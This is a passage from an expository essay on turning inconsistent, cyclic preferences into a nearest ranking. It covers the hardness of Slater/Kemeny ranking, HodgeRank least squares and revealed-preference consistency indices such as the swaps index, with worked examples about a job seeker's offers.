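| 30 | 435 | about 2.7 × 10³² | about 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ | about 10³⁰¹ |

An ordinary computer can run even the full search for ten options, and the search by groups is easy for 20. Neither search could finish with 1,000 options. Exact methods were once much more limited. *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices* (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995) cites an efficient algorithm for fewer than ten options.

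Probably no exact method is fast in every case. Hudry (2010), in *On the complexity of Slater's problems*, showed that Slater's problem is NP-hard, and niplav uses this result. Slater's problem is to find the ranking that reverses the fewest preferences when a person has a strict preference in every pair. A method for solving it whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of options would also give fast methods for many other problems, for which decades of research have found none. When every pair has a strict preference, the edit distance is exactly twice the number of reversals, so a fast method for niplav's problem would also solve Slater's.

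Part of the difficulty is proving that a ranking is the nearest. It's easy to count the preferences a ranking overturns, and finding one that overturns fewer is enough to show that it isn't the nearest. Proving that it is means showing that no ranking overturns fewer. Suppose a ranking overturns 40 preferences. If we can find 40 cycles with no arrow in common, we know that 40 is the minimum, because every ranking must overturn at least one preference in each cycle. Many graphs don't have enough such cycles for this to work.

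The problem is still hard if we only want the best option. *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) shows that it is hard to decide whether a given option comes first in some nearest ranking, even when the preferences come from a majority vote among seven voters. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* extends the hardness to majorities among three rankings. So a person who prefers whichever option wins on most of three criteria, as May's students did, can produce a hard case when there are many options.

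Many large cases are easier than these results suggest. Two options can be in the same cycle only if a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. We can therefore group the options that are connected in this way and rank each group separately, as Maas and colleagues recommend. If someone has 200 options but the largest group contains 12, we only have to solve several problems of 12 options or fewer. Most people in the experiments on ordinary goods were close to consistent, so their groups may often be small. However, a single preference for the last option over the first can put every option in one group.

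For large tangles, we have to approximate. A standard method, which resembles the sorting routine quicksort, needs a strict preference between every two options. It picks an option at random, puts everything the person prefers to it above and everything else below, and repeats this within each part. On average, it overturns at most three times as many preferences as necessary.

The proof relies on circular triads. The method overturns a preference for Y over X only when it picks an option P that loses to X and beats Y, so the three options form a circular triad. For each triad, let p be the probability that the method picks one of its options while all three are still in the same part. This pick overturns one of the triad's three preferences, each with probability p/3, so the expected number of reversals is the sum of p over all triads. The method can overturn each preference only once, so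 the values of p/3 for the triads containing that preference add up to at most 1. Every ranking, including the nearest, must overturn at least one preference in each triad. It must therefore overturn at least as many preferences as the sum of p/3 over all triads, which is a third of the method's average.

Other approximations lack such a guarantee but may do better in practice. niplav cites work by Sun and colleagues on recovering hierarchies from noisy data, in which a vote among several methods usually removed fewer arrows than simple approximations of the minimum feedback arc set did.

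Ana is unlikely to need any of this for job offers, because she would tire of answering questions before there were too many jobs for a computer to handle. Comparing every pair of ten jobs takes 45 questions, and comparing every pair of 1,000 would take almost half a million. Thousands of options are more likely when each one combines smaller decisions, since ten yes-or-no decisions already give 1,024 combinations. A program would then have to infer most of her preferences from general rules or past choices. It could find a ranking that overturns fairly few of them, but might not be able to determine whether another ranking overturns fewer, or whether thousands of others do equally well.

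## What changes when some preferences are stronger than others?

Counting reversals left Ana with three tied rankings because it gives her $6,000 preference for A over B the same weight as her $1,000 preference for C over A. There are two main ways to use the strengths. One penalizes a ranking more for reversing a strong preference than a weak one. The other gives the options scores whose differences are as close as possible to the strengths. Both methods rank A first, but they rank B and C differently.

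### Overturning the weakest preference

The weighted reversal cost of a ranking is the total strength of the preferences it overturns. For Ana, in thousands of dollars, the costs are:

| Ranking | Preferences overturned | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 6 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 7 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 8 |

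The tie is gone, and A, B, C is the only nearest ranking. If a person's preferences contain a single cycle, the smallest change that makes them consistent is always to break the cycle at its weakest preference.

When cycles overlap, the solution that minimizes the total strength of the overturned preferences may overturn a strong one. Suppose someone's strongest preference has strength 6 and belongs to two cycles that share no other preference. If the weakest of the other preferences in each cycle has strength 4, keeping the strongest preference means overturning two others with a total strength of 8, whereas overturning it breaks both cycles for a total of 6.

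Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, prove that the lowest total strength of preferences a ranking can reverse equals the smallest total amount by which we have to weaken a person's preferences before some ranking agrees with all of them. A preference of strength zero counts as agreeing with either order, so for Ana it's enough to weaken C over A from 1 to 0. Jiang and colleagues also note that finding the ranking with the lowest total is NP-hard. It is at least as hard as minimizing the number of reversals, which is the special case where all the strengths are equal.

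### Fitting scores to the strengths

Jiang and colleagues recommend a different method, now usually called HodgeRank. It gives each option a score and chooses the scores by least squares. Write m(X, Y) for the strength of the person's preference for X over Y, with a minus sign if they prefer Y. Ana's m(A, B) is 6, so her m(B, A) is −6. The method finds the scores s that make the sum of

[s(X) − s(Y) − m(X, Y)]²

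over all compared pairs as small as possible.

If Ana has compared every pair, we can find the scores by hand. At the minimum, a tiny change in s(X) must leave the sum unchanged, which means that

sum over the other options Y of [s(X) − s(Y) − m(X, Y)] = 0.

Only differences between scores matter, so we can make all the scores add up to zero. With n options, the equation then reduces to

s(X) = (the sum of X's margins over the other options) / n.

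An option's score is therefore its average margin, counting a margin of zero against itself. For Ana,

- s(A) = (6 − 1)/3 = 5/3
- s(C) = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3
- s(B) = (2 − 6)/3 = −4/3

The ranking is A, C, B, with A worth $2,000 more than C, and C worth $1,000 more than B. This overturns two of Ana's three preferences:

| Preference | Stated strength | Fitted strength | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
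| B over C | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The discarded amounts add up to 9, the $9,000 that the recruiter could take from Ana in one circuit of the money pump. Least squares removes the pump by subtracting an equal share of that total from every link. In any cycle of three, it therefore reverses each preference weaker than the average of the three. Ana's average is 3, so it reverses both B over C and C over A. If B over C had been worth 5, the average would have been 4, and both methods would have given the order A, B, C.

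It may seem odd to put C above B when Ana prefers B by $2,000. The method also considers how B and C each compare with A. B loses to A by 6, whereas C beats A by 1, so by this indirect route B is 7 worse than C. In general,

s(X) − s(Y) = [2m(X, Y) + the sum over every other option Z of (m(X, Z) + m(Z, Y))] / n.

The direct comparison counts twice and each indirect route counts once. For B and C, this gives (2 × 2 − 7)/3 = −1. With 20 options there are 18 indirect routes, so the direct opinion about a pair gets a tenth of the weight. That may be sensible if the direct opinion is a rough guess. It's harder to defend if A withdraws its offer, because we would then be telling Ana to take C over B based on how each compared with a job she can no longer have.

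The least-squares scores put C above B, but they fit only slightly better than the best scores that don't. Those scores tie B and C and put A 2.5 above both. Their squared errors add up to 28.5, compared with 27 for the least-squares scores.

The result also depends on squaring the errors. Jiang and colleagues consider adding up their absolute sizes instead, which makes the result less sensitive to one wildly wrong answer. For Ana, this method allows all six rankings. Any consistent set of strengths must remove 9 from her cycle, so the smallest possible total error is 9, and every way of dividing that 9 among the three links reaches it as long as no link gets stronger. Taking it all from C over A gives the ranking A, B, C, and taking it all from A over B gives B, C, A.

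### Elections and computing time

For complete rankings, least squares gives the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower, so with n candidates, their first choice gets n − 1 points and their last gets 0. If every preference has strength 1, a candidate with more points also has a higher average margin.

If we treat the three criteria in May's experiment as voters, each marriage partner gets 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, so all three tie. Least squares also gives three equal scores if we ignore how strong Ana's preferences are and set each strength to 1. Equal scores mean indifference among all three options, which niplav wanted to avoid, although niplav also proposes using least squares on preferences without strengths.

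The two methods can't disagree completely. In a ranking that minimizes the total weight of reversed preferences, moving the first option to the bottom would change that total by the sum of the option's margins, so the sum can't be negative. Similarly, the last option's margins can't have a positive sum. The first option's least-squares score is therefore at least as high as the last option's. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that the reverse also holds: in the ranking with the least reversed weight, the option that least squares puts first won't be below the one it puts last. Apart from these limits, the two orders can differ in any way.

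Least squares is also much faster. Jiang and colleagues say it takes about n³ operations for n options, even when some comparisons are missing. For 1,000 options that is around a billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010) also describes least squares as faster than methods that have to search through orderings, and adds that it gives the options' relative strengths as well as their order. The speed comes from allowing the scores to be any numbers, which turns the search into a set of linear equations.

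### The consistent part and the circular part

The least-squares fit splits Ana's strengths into two parts. The consistent part is 3, −1 and −2 around the cycle, and comes from the scores. The circular part is 3, 3 and 3, and doesn't favor any job, because each job gains 3 in one comparison and loses 3 in the other. Jiang and colleagues show that every set of strengths splits into two such parts in exactly one way, and that the two parts' sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the original strengths. For Ana, the consistent part contributes 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 and the circular part 27, which add up to 6² + 2² + 1² = 41.

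The circular share is 27/41, or about 66%. It would be 0 if Ana's strengths all came from one utility function, and 1 if the three links of her cycle were equally strong. Jiang and colleagues treat a small circular share as a certificate that the scores are reliable. If the share is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative about the data than the cycles are.

They also offer a check for individual pairs, which is to divide the circular part by the fitted difference. If the absolute value of the result is above 1, the ranking of that pair is doubtful. Ana's results are 1 for A and B, 1.5 for C and A, and 3 for B and C. Her scores are therefore least reliable for B and C, which are also the jobs the two methods rank differently.

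A person's preferences can have a circular part without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) gives examples like this one. Someone prefers X to Y by 2, Y to Z by 2 and X to Z by 1. The ranking X, Y, Z fits these preferences, but the strengths don't add up, because the first two imply that X beats Z by 4. Least squares changes the strengths to 1, 1 and 2 and keeps the ranking.

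With other strengths, the least-squares method can change the ranking even when there is no cycle. Suppose a person prefers X to Y by 1, X to Z by 1 and Y to Z by 10. The scores are 2/3 for X, 3 for Y and −11/3 for Z, so Y comes first even though the person prefers X to both alternatives. Minimizing the total strength of reversed preferences keeps the ranking X, Y, Z, because that ranking reverses none of them.

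Least squares therefore uses a stricter standard of consistency, which niplav calls weight-transitivity. It requires the strength of the preference for X over Z to equal the strength for X over Y plus the strength for Y over Z. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own strength, but nine numbers are enough to fix ten scores up to a constant. By Singh and Davidov's count, the other 36 dimensions belong to the circular part. Anyone who answers the 45 questions separately will almost certainly have some circular part, and so won't meet the standard exactly.

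With four or more options, we can't always say which cycle is causing the inconsistency. Singh and Davidov show that a single cycle through three options can also be written as a combination of three cycles that each pass through a fourth option. They look for the description with the fewest cycles, but sometimes two or more descriptions tie.

### When some comparisons are missing

If the person hasn't compared every pair, we add up the squared errors over only the pairs they have compared. Each option's score then equals the average score of the options it was compared with, plus its average margin over them. Csató (2015), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, points out that a score therefore depends on the strength of an option's opponents as well as on its own results. For example, beating a good job by $1,000 raises an option's score more than beating a bad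 one by $1,000.

If Ana prefers C to her fourth offer, D, by $500 and again has no view on how D compares with A or B, least squares puts D exactly $500 below C and leaves the other differences unchanged. The ranking is then A, C, D, B, with D worth $500 more than B. Ana never compared D with B, and the $500 difference between them depends partly on the doubtful placing of C above B.

Least squares can't always fill in missing comparisons. Suppose the jobs fall into two groups, and Ana only compares jobs within the same group. We can then add any constant to all the scores in one group without changing the fit, so we can't use the scores to compare jobs across groups.

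### The self-torturer

When some pairs haven't been compared, any test that looks at three options at a time can also miss a cycle. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle of compared options is consistent, but the preference strengths around the outer loop don't add up to zero. If every pair has been compared, any inconsistency appears in some group of three.

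*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), a famous thought experiment in philosophy, has a similar loop. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small for him to feel. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, but he can never move back down. At every step he prefers to go up, since he gains money and feels no worse. But at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

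Let each option be a setting together with the money he has earned by then. In units of $10,000, he prefers each setting to the one below it by 1, and he prefers setting 0 to setting 1000 by some amount W greater than 1. These 1,001 comparisons form a single cycle. We assume no others, so we don't know, for example, how he compares setting 0 with setting 300.

- The reversal count gives 1,001 tied rankings, because overturning any one preference breaks the cycle. Each setting comes first in exactly one of them.
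- Weighted reversal cost keeps the preference for 0 over 1000, because it's the strongest, and overturns one of the 1,000 steps. This leaves 1,000 tied rankings, with every setting except 1000 in first place once.
- Least squares puts 0 first, 1 second, and so on down to 1000.

To see why, add up the strengths around the cycle, which gives 1000 + W. Least squares takes an equal share from each of the 1,001 links, so each step up changes the score by

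1 − (1000 + W)/1001 = −(W − 1)/1001.

If W is 101, he would pay about $1 million more than his earnings to be back at 0. Each step up then lowers the score by about 0.1, or $1,000. The method overturns all 1,000 step preferences to satisfy the single preference between the two ends.

Neither answer seems satisfactory. Weighted reversal cost excludes only the highest setting, so it doesn't settle whether he should stop at 10 or 999. Under least squares, he shouldn't start, even if W is only slightly above 1. If W were slightly below 1, he should go to 1000. Most people would probably want to stop somewhere in between, after earning a fair amount of money for little pain.

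The missing comparisons largely explain this result. There are 500,500 pairs of settings, and the self-torturer can feel the difference between settings that are far enough apart. Suppose his preferences follow a smooth scale of value that peaks at setting 200, for every pair except neighbours. Each setting's score would average his margins over all the other settings, only one or two of which are neighbours. The margin of 1 over the setting below would also nearly cancel the margin of −1 against the setting above. The highest score would therefore be at or very near 200. So least squares can give a reasonable answer here, but only if we ask him about settings he can tell apart.

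### Ratios and continuous choices

In some surveys, people judge how many times better one option is than another. Suppose someone says that A is 16 times as good as B, B is twice as good as C, and C is twice as good as A. If these judgements were consistent, the three ratios would multiply to 1, but they multiply to 64.

Taking logarithms turns the ratios into differences, so we can use least squares as before. Each option's weight is then the geometric mean of its ratios to all the options, including itself. The weights are 2 for A, 1 for C and 1/2 for B. This fit divides each of the three stated ratios by 4, the cube root of their product, 64.

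Thomas Saaty, who developed a widely used decision method based on such ratios, chose the weights differently. In his method, an option's weight is proportional to the sum of its ratios to all the options, each multiplied by the weight of the option it's compared with. These weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios. With three options, they are always the same as the geometric mean's. With four or more, according to *Pairwise ranking* (2011), the two methods' rankings can differ in any way. The geometric mean has the advantage that asking "how many times worse?" instead of "how many times better?" always reverses its ranking, which isn't always true of Saaty's weights.

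Options can also vary continuously. niplav describes a 2020 proposal by Aird and Shovelain for representing preferences as arrows on a map of possible situations, whose axes might be wealth and security. The arrow at each point shows which way the person would like to move and how strongly. If the arrows all point uphill on some landscape, the height of the landscape is a utility function. If the arrows have curl, meaning they tend to circulate, no such landscape exists. Aird and Shovelain suggest removing the circulating part with Helmholtz decomposition, a tool from physics.

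For example, let the arrow at the point (x, y) be (1 − y, 1 + x). It is the sum of (1, 1), which points uphill on the landscape x + y, and (−y, x), which circles counterclockwise around (0, 0). Over one counterclockwise trip around a circle of radius 1, the first part adds up to 0 and the second to 2π, which corresponds to the $9,000 in Ana's cycle. Discarding the second part leaves the utility function x + y.

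In the continuous version, the arrow (1, 1) has no curl, but it is also a steady flow that never builds up anywhere, so it could belong to either part until we specify what happens at the edge of the map. If we use a disc around (0, 0) and require that the circulating part not cross its edge, the split above is the only one possible, and it is also the least-squares answer. On a map with a hole, arrows can circulate around the hole without any curl elsewhere, much like the self-torturer's loop without triangles. Someone who enjoys variety may really want to keep moving around the circle, in which case the options should be whole histories rather than single situations.

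### What do the strengths measure?

Both methods treat the strengths as numbers that we can add, so it matters what they measure. Jiang and colleagues list four possibilities for data from many people: differences between ratings, ratios of ratings, how much more often people choose one option than the other, and the logarithm of the odds of choosing it.

If Ana rates each job separately from 1 to 10, the differences between her ratings are consistent because each job has one number. A cycle can appear only if she compares the jobs in pairs, so separate ratings might hide a real conflict in what she wants.

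How often a person chooses one option over another doesn't measure how much they care about the difference. Most people would choose $10 over $9 every time, although little is at stake, and someone might be evenly divided between two careers that would lead to very different lives. The scale used for preference strength can also change the ranking. Suppose someone chooses A over B 99% of the time, B over C 80% and C over A 55%. Least squares gives A, B, C if we use the differences in frequency (0.98, 0.60 and 0.10), but A, C, B if we use the log odds (about 4.6, 1.4 and 0.2). Weighted reversal cost gives A, B, C both times, because C over A is the weakest preference on either scale.

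Frequencies make more sense as weights if they indicate how likely a preference is to be correct. When a person makes independent errors around a true ranking, at the same rate for every pair, the ranking that makes their answers most likely is the one that reverses the fewest of them. If the error rate e varies from pair to pair, it is the one whose reversed preferences have the lowest total weight, where each weight is the logarithm of (1 − e)/e. These weights measure confidence, so a strong preference deserves more weight only if the person is less likely to be wrong about it.

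Least squares suits a different kind of error. Singh and Davidov model each stated strength as a true value plus a random error, with the same typical size of error for every pair. If the true values have no circular part and the errors follow a normal distribution, the least-squares scores make the answers most likely. For Ana, these scores would imply that she was off by $3,000 in each of her three answers. It seems at least as plausible that she judged A against B and B against C roughly correctly and got the small preference for C over A wrong, in which case the ranking A, B, C is the better estimate.

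We measured the strength of Ana's preferences by pay cuts, but $1,000 may not mean the same to her in every job. Suppose A pays $90,000, B pays $40,000 and C pays $100,000. As shares of the preferred job's salary, her strengths are about 6.7% for A over B, 5% for B over C and 1% for C over A. Only C over A is below the average of about 4.2%, so least squares now reverses only that preference and ranks the jobs A, B, C. B and C have swapped places because we measured the pay cuts in percentages instead of dollars, even though Ana's answers are the same.

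A more basic problem with willingness to pay is that Ana's answers don't give each option a single price. Jiang and colleagues compare rankings with a market where people exchange goods directly. Each good can have a single price only if nobody can profit by trading around a loop, and Ana's money pump is a profitable loop. Ana says directly that A is worth $6,000 more to her than B. But she also prefers C to A by $1,000 and B to C by $2,000, which makes A worth $3,000 less than B.

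Ana's figure of $6,000 still predicts the most she would give up in that one trade. But it doesn't measure the difference in value between A and B, because her preferences don't give either job a single value. The least-squares difference of $3,000 is an average of her two answers, with the direct one counted twice, and she might not accept it as the difference in what the jobs are worth to her.

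## How is nearness measured from choices?

Economists often study what people choose rather than asking how much they prefer one thing to another, partly because supermarket receipts and similar records show only choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in a draft of *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, give another reason: in standard welfare economics, a policymaker tries to reproduce the decisions people would have made freely. The policymaker can use a ranking that explains all of someone's choices, if one exists. Otherwise, the policymaker needs the nearest ranking, and finding it requires a way to measure the distance between a ranking and a set of choices.

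Each recorded choice consists of a menu M and the option c that the person chose from it. A menu can be a short list, like Ana's job offers, or everything a person can afford at certain prices. A ranking R explains the choice if it puts c above everything else in M. Let f(M, c) be the share of recorded choices in which the person faced M and chose c.

Choices from menus of more than two options can break ties left by pairwise choices. Suppose Ana chooses job A over job B, B over C, and C over A, once each, and then picks A when all three are available. The ranking A, B, C conflicts with only one of her four choices, and each of the other five rankings conflicts with at least two. We no longer need the strengths of her preferences to find a single nearest ranking.

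### Measuring inconsistency in money

Suppose a shopper spends $100 a month on meat and vegetables. In January, meat costs $6 a kilo and vegetables cost $4, and she buys 10 kilos of each. In February, meat costs $2 and vegetables cost $6, and she buys 5 kilos of meat and 15 of vegetables. February's basket would have cost her $90 in January, and January's basket would have cost her $80 in February. Each month she could have bought the other month's basket and had money left for more food, so if she prefers more food to less, no ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

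Economists usually test for such cycles with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. A basket X is revealed preferred to Y if the person bought X when Y was affordable, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. If X is revealed preferred to Y, the axiom requires that the person never bought Y when X cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some continuous utility function that increases with every good explains them all.

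This test is pass or fail, so economists have developed indices of how badly people fail it. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews four of them. Three of the four can be written as a search for the best ranking. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester) shows this for two of those three, Afriat's index and Houtman and Maks's, and also for Varian's index, which is not among the four.

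Let w(X, M) be the smallest share of budget M we must remove to make X unaffordable. For the shopper, this share is 10% for February's basket in January and 20% for January's basket in February.

Afriat's index is the smallest cut that removes every cycle when we apply it to all the budgets:

min over rankings R of the largest w(X, M) among all the cases where the person chose c from M but R ranks X above c.

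If we cut both of the shopper's budgets by just over 10%, she can no longer afford February's basket in January, and the cycle disappears. Her index is therefore 10%. Many economists instead report the remaining 90% as an efficiency score.

Varian's index allows a different cut for each budget and averages them:

min over R of the sum of f(M, c) × [the largest w(X, M) among the options in M that R ranks above c].

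January's budget needs a 10% cut and February's needs none, so the shopper's index is 5%.

Houtman and Maks ignore the size of the cuts and find the smallest share of choices that we have to drop:

min over R of the sum of f(M, c) over the choices that R doesn't explain.

For the shopper this is one purchase in two, or 50%. Gerasimou used the same measure for the gift-card choices.

The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much a trader could take from the shopper. The trader buys February's basket at January's prices for $90 and January's basket at February's prices for $80. He then sells her each basket for the $100 she was willing to pay for it, and makes $30. If p₁ and p₂ are the two months' prices and x₁ and x₂ the baskets, the index for this cycle is

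[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (10 + 20)/200 = 15%.

When there are several cycles, Chen and colleagues average this share over the cycles of two baskets.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index instead looks for the cheapest set B of revealed preferences whose removal leaves no cycle:

min over B of [the sum of pᵢ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) over the removed preferences for xᵢ over xⱼ] / [total spending].

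Removing the January preference costs $10 and removing the February one costs $20, so the minimum cost index is 10/200, or 5%. This is the weighted reversal cost with money as the weight. The money pump index instead adds up the whole cycle, like the $9,000 in Ana's. Dean and Martin's minimum cost index equals Varian's index here, but the two can differ when one purchase conflicts with several others. Varian's index counts only the largest cut that the purchase needs, while Dean and Martin's adds up the cost of every preference removed.

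| Index | Shopper's score | Ranking it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 10% | February's basket first |
| Varian | 5% | February's basket first |
| Houtman-Maks | 50% | both orders tie |
| Money pump | 15% | none, only a score |
| Minimum cost | 5% | February's basket first |

Another approach, which also gives only a score, is to count the pairs of choices that contradict each other.

The indices based on money depend on prices as well as on what the person wants. Suppose someone faces the same budget 100 times and chooses the cheaper of two baskets 99 times and the more expensive one once. Afriat's index ranks the more expensive basket first, because a smaller budget cut makes it unaffordable. Varian's index accounts for how often each basket was chosen, but it can still rank the more expensive one first if the price difference is large enough. These indices may be useful for measuring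 wasted money, but they can rank a person's values oddly.

### Counting the better options passed over

Apesteguia and Ballester propose the swaps index, which doesn't use prices. For each choice, it counts how many options on the menu a ranking puts above the one the person chose. The index is the smallest possible average of these counts:

I(f) = min over R of the sum of f(M, c) × [the number of options in M that R ranks above c].

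The nearest ranking is whichever R gives this minimum. The count is how many options would have to swap places with c for R to explain the choice.

Their first example shows how the swaps index differs from counting mistakes. Suppose someone ranks five options from 1 to 5. They choose ten times from each of the 26 menus with at least two options, and all 260 choices fit the ranking. Then they choose once more from the full menu and don't take option 1. The swaps index is 1/261 if they take option 2 and 4/261 if they take option 5. The original ranking is still the nearest in both cases, because any other ranking would reverse at least one pair from which they chose the same option all ten times.

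When stray choices are rare and there are k options, a stray choice of the worst option scores k − 1 times as much as a stray choice of the second best. The Houtman-Maks index is 1/261 in both cases because we have to drop one choice either way. If option 1 is the cheapest on the menu, Varian's index is also the same for both mistakes, because the cut has to make option 1 unaffordable.

Counting contradictions can even score a smaller mistake higher than a larger one. Suppose a person's consistent choices rank option 1 first, option 2 second and option 3 third, and 70% of those choices are between options 1 and 2, with 10% from each of the other three menus. A stray choice of option 2 from all three options then contradicts far more of the consistent choices than a stray choice of option 3 does, and scores about 2.7 times as high.

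The swaps index is closely related to the weighted reversal cost. Each time a person picks Y from a menu that also contains X, we can count one point for Y over X. A ranking's total number of swaps is then the number of points it overturns. When Ana picks A from all three jobs, A gets one point over B and one over C. The point over C cancels the one C got over A in their direct comparison, leaving only A over B and B over C. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that computing the index is equivalent to the linear ordering problem, which is to find the ranking that overturns the least total weight, so it is just as hard in general, but the same algorithms work.

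Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that ties are rare. Two rankings tie only if the choice frequencies satisfy an exact equation. The frequencies that satisfy it have measure zero, so frequencies drawn at random from a continuous range would produce a tie with probability zero. Ana's three pairwise choices still produce a tie, because each makes up exactly a third of the record. With one choice per menu, as they acknowledge, ties have a positive probability, which shrinks towards zero as the number of options grows.

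A ranking can be the unique nearest one even when the person gave us little reason to prefer it, because the frequencies depend partly on which menus the person happened to face. If a recruiter asks Ana to choose between A and C twice and between each other pair once, and she always answers as before, C over A gets twice the weight. The ranking A, B, C then has two swaps, while B, C, A and C, A, B have one each, even though Ana hasn't changed her mind. Giving every menu equal weight would avoid this, but it would discard the extra evidence from asking again.

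### Seven axioms

Apesteguia and Ballester support their index with seven axioms:

- Continuity: a small change in the choice frequencies never makes the index jump.
- Rationality: the index is zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice.
- Concavity: if we pool two sets of choices, the index is at least as high as the weighted average of their separate indices.
- Piecewise linearity: the possible sets of choices divide into as many regions as there are rankings, and within a region, the index of a mixture is the weighted average of the indices of its parts.
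- Ordinal consistency: a rare mistake counts the same however the person ranks the options that aren't on the menu.
- Disjoint composition: if we split a menu into two smaller menus that share only the chosen option, a rare mistake in the large menu counts as much as making that choice in both smaller ones.
- Neutrality: renaming the options doesn't change the index.

They prove that only the swaps index and positive multiples of it satisfy all seven axioms. The Houtman-Maks index satisfies every axiom except disjoint composition. Varian's index fails both disjoint composition and neutrality, and Afriat's satisfies only rationality and concavity.

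The choice between the swaps and Houtman-Maks indices therefore depends on the disjoint composition axiom, which makes choosing the worst of five options count as four mistakes. Apesteguia and Ballester defend the axiom by arguing that standard welfare analysis is built from comparisons between pairs. But it makes the swaps index sensitive to near-duplicates. If an employer advertises the same job four times with slightly different start dates, overlooking it counts as four mistakes instead of one.

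We could give each swap its own weight, so that passing over a much better option counts for more. Apesteguia and Ballester show that dropping neutrality allows weights that depend on the two options, and dropping ordinal consistency allows weights that depend on their positions in the ranking. But these weights have to come from something other than the choices, and the point of using only choices was to avoid asking people how strong their preferences are.

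### Results for children and students

Apesteguia and Ballester applied the index to an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in which 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 twenty-one-year-olds chose bundles of two goods from 11 menus. Choices were inconsistent for 74% of the seven-year-olds, 38% of the eleven-year-olds and 35% of the twenty-one-year-olds. Apesteguia and Ballester computed the swaps and Houtman-Maks indices using only rankings that put a bundle above any other with less of at least one good and no more of either.

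Seventy of the 128 participants were fully consistent. Among the other 58, the swaps index had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the Houtman-Maks index, 0.83 with the count of contradictions and 0.51 with Afriat's index. So in this experiment, counting the options people passed over (the swaps index) ranked them in nearly the same order as counting their mistakes (the Houtman-Maks index). Many participants made a single mild mistake, which scores 1/11 on both indices.

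A few people's scores differed noticeably between indices. We can make participant 119 consistent by dropping two choices, but in those choices they passed over five better bundles, so their Houtman-Maks index is 2/11 and their swaps index is 5/11. Participant 60 made three mild mistakes and scores 3/11 on both. Participant 119 is therefore less inconsistent than participant 60 by the Houtman-Maks index, but more inconsistent by the swaps index. Participant 12 had a fairly low Afriat index of 0.125, but made three mistakes, passing over six better bundles in total.

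The experiment can tell us how much the scores differ, but not which index finds the ranking closest to what the participants really wanted.

### Recovering a true ranking

Suppose someone has a true ranking but makes mistakes when choosing. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers this ranking if, for any two options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from menus containing both. For the result to be unique, every menu has to appear in the data, and the person has to choose the better option strictly more often from those menus whenever the data include a direct choice between the two.

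The proof works like sorting a list by exchanging neighbours. If a candidate ranking differs from the true one, it has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. We exchange them. This affects only the swaps for menus that contain both options, and the total changes by

(choices of the worse option) − (choices of the better option),

counted over those menus. By assumption this is never positive, so the exchange can't make the fit worse. We repeat this until we reach the true ranking.

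Three familiar kinds of mistake satisfy the condition. A person may judge each option's value with a random error, where the errors within a menu are independent and follow the same distribution. They may usually pick the best option but occasionally pick another by mistake. Or they may accept some randomness in their choices because controlling them takes effort. In the 2013 draft, Apesteguia and Ballester also claimed that the index can recover the preference that doesn't depend on ownership, despite the endowment effect, in which people value things more because they own them.

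They argue that the Houtman-Maks index can't always recover the true ranking when their condition holds. For example, suppose someone's true ranking is X, Y, Z, and they choose ten times from each menu. They always take X over Y and X over Z, and their other choices are:

| Menu | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y and Z | – | 4 | 6 |
| X, Y and Z | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The person chooses Y eight times and Z seven times from the two menus that contain both. The ranking X, Y, Z therefore needs 12 swaps and the ranking X, Z, Y needs 13, so the swaps index recovers the true ranking, X, Y, Z. The Houtman-Maks index instead puts Z above Y, because the ranking X, Z, Y leaves only 9 choices unexplained, compared with 11 for X, Y, Z.

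This advantage disappears for the three kinds of mistake above. With each kind, a better option is chosen at least as often as a worse one from the same menu, so no option on a menu is chosen more often than the best one. The true ranking then explains as many choices as any ranking could, and the Houtman-Maks index recovers it too.

*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) describes a case where the swaps index does worse. In its model, a person deliberates with a fixed probability and picks the best option. The rest of the time they choose on impulse, with probabilities proportional to how attractive or noticeable each option is. If these impulses favour the options in the same order as the person's true preferences, however, the swaps index always recovers the true ranking, no matter how often each menu appears.

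The swaps index can fail when impulses and preferences conflict. In one example, the person truly ranks X, Y, Z and deliberates 60% of the time, but their impulses strongly favour Z (the weights are 0.25 for X, 0.05 for Y and 0.70 for Z). They choose Y over Z about 63% of the time. When X is also available, they choose Z 28% of the time and Y only 2%, because deliberation now leads them to X. If they face these two menus equally often, they pick Z slightly more often than Y, and the swaps index gives the ranking X, Z, Y. The Houtman-Maks index gives the right ranking here. It always does in this model if the person deliberates more than half the time, because they then choose the best available option more than half the time in every menu.

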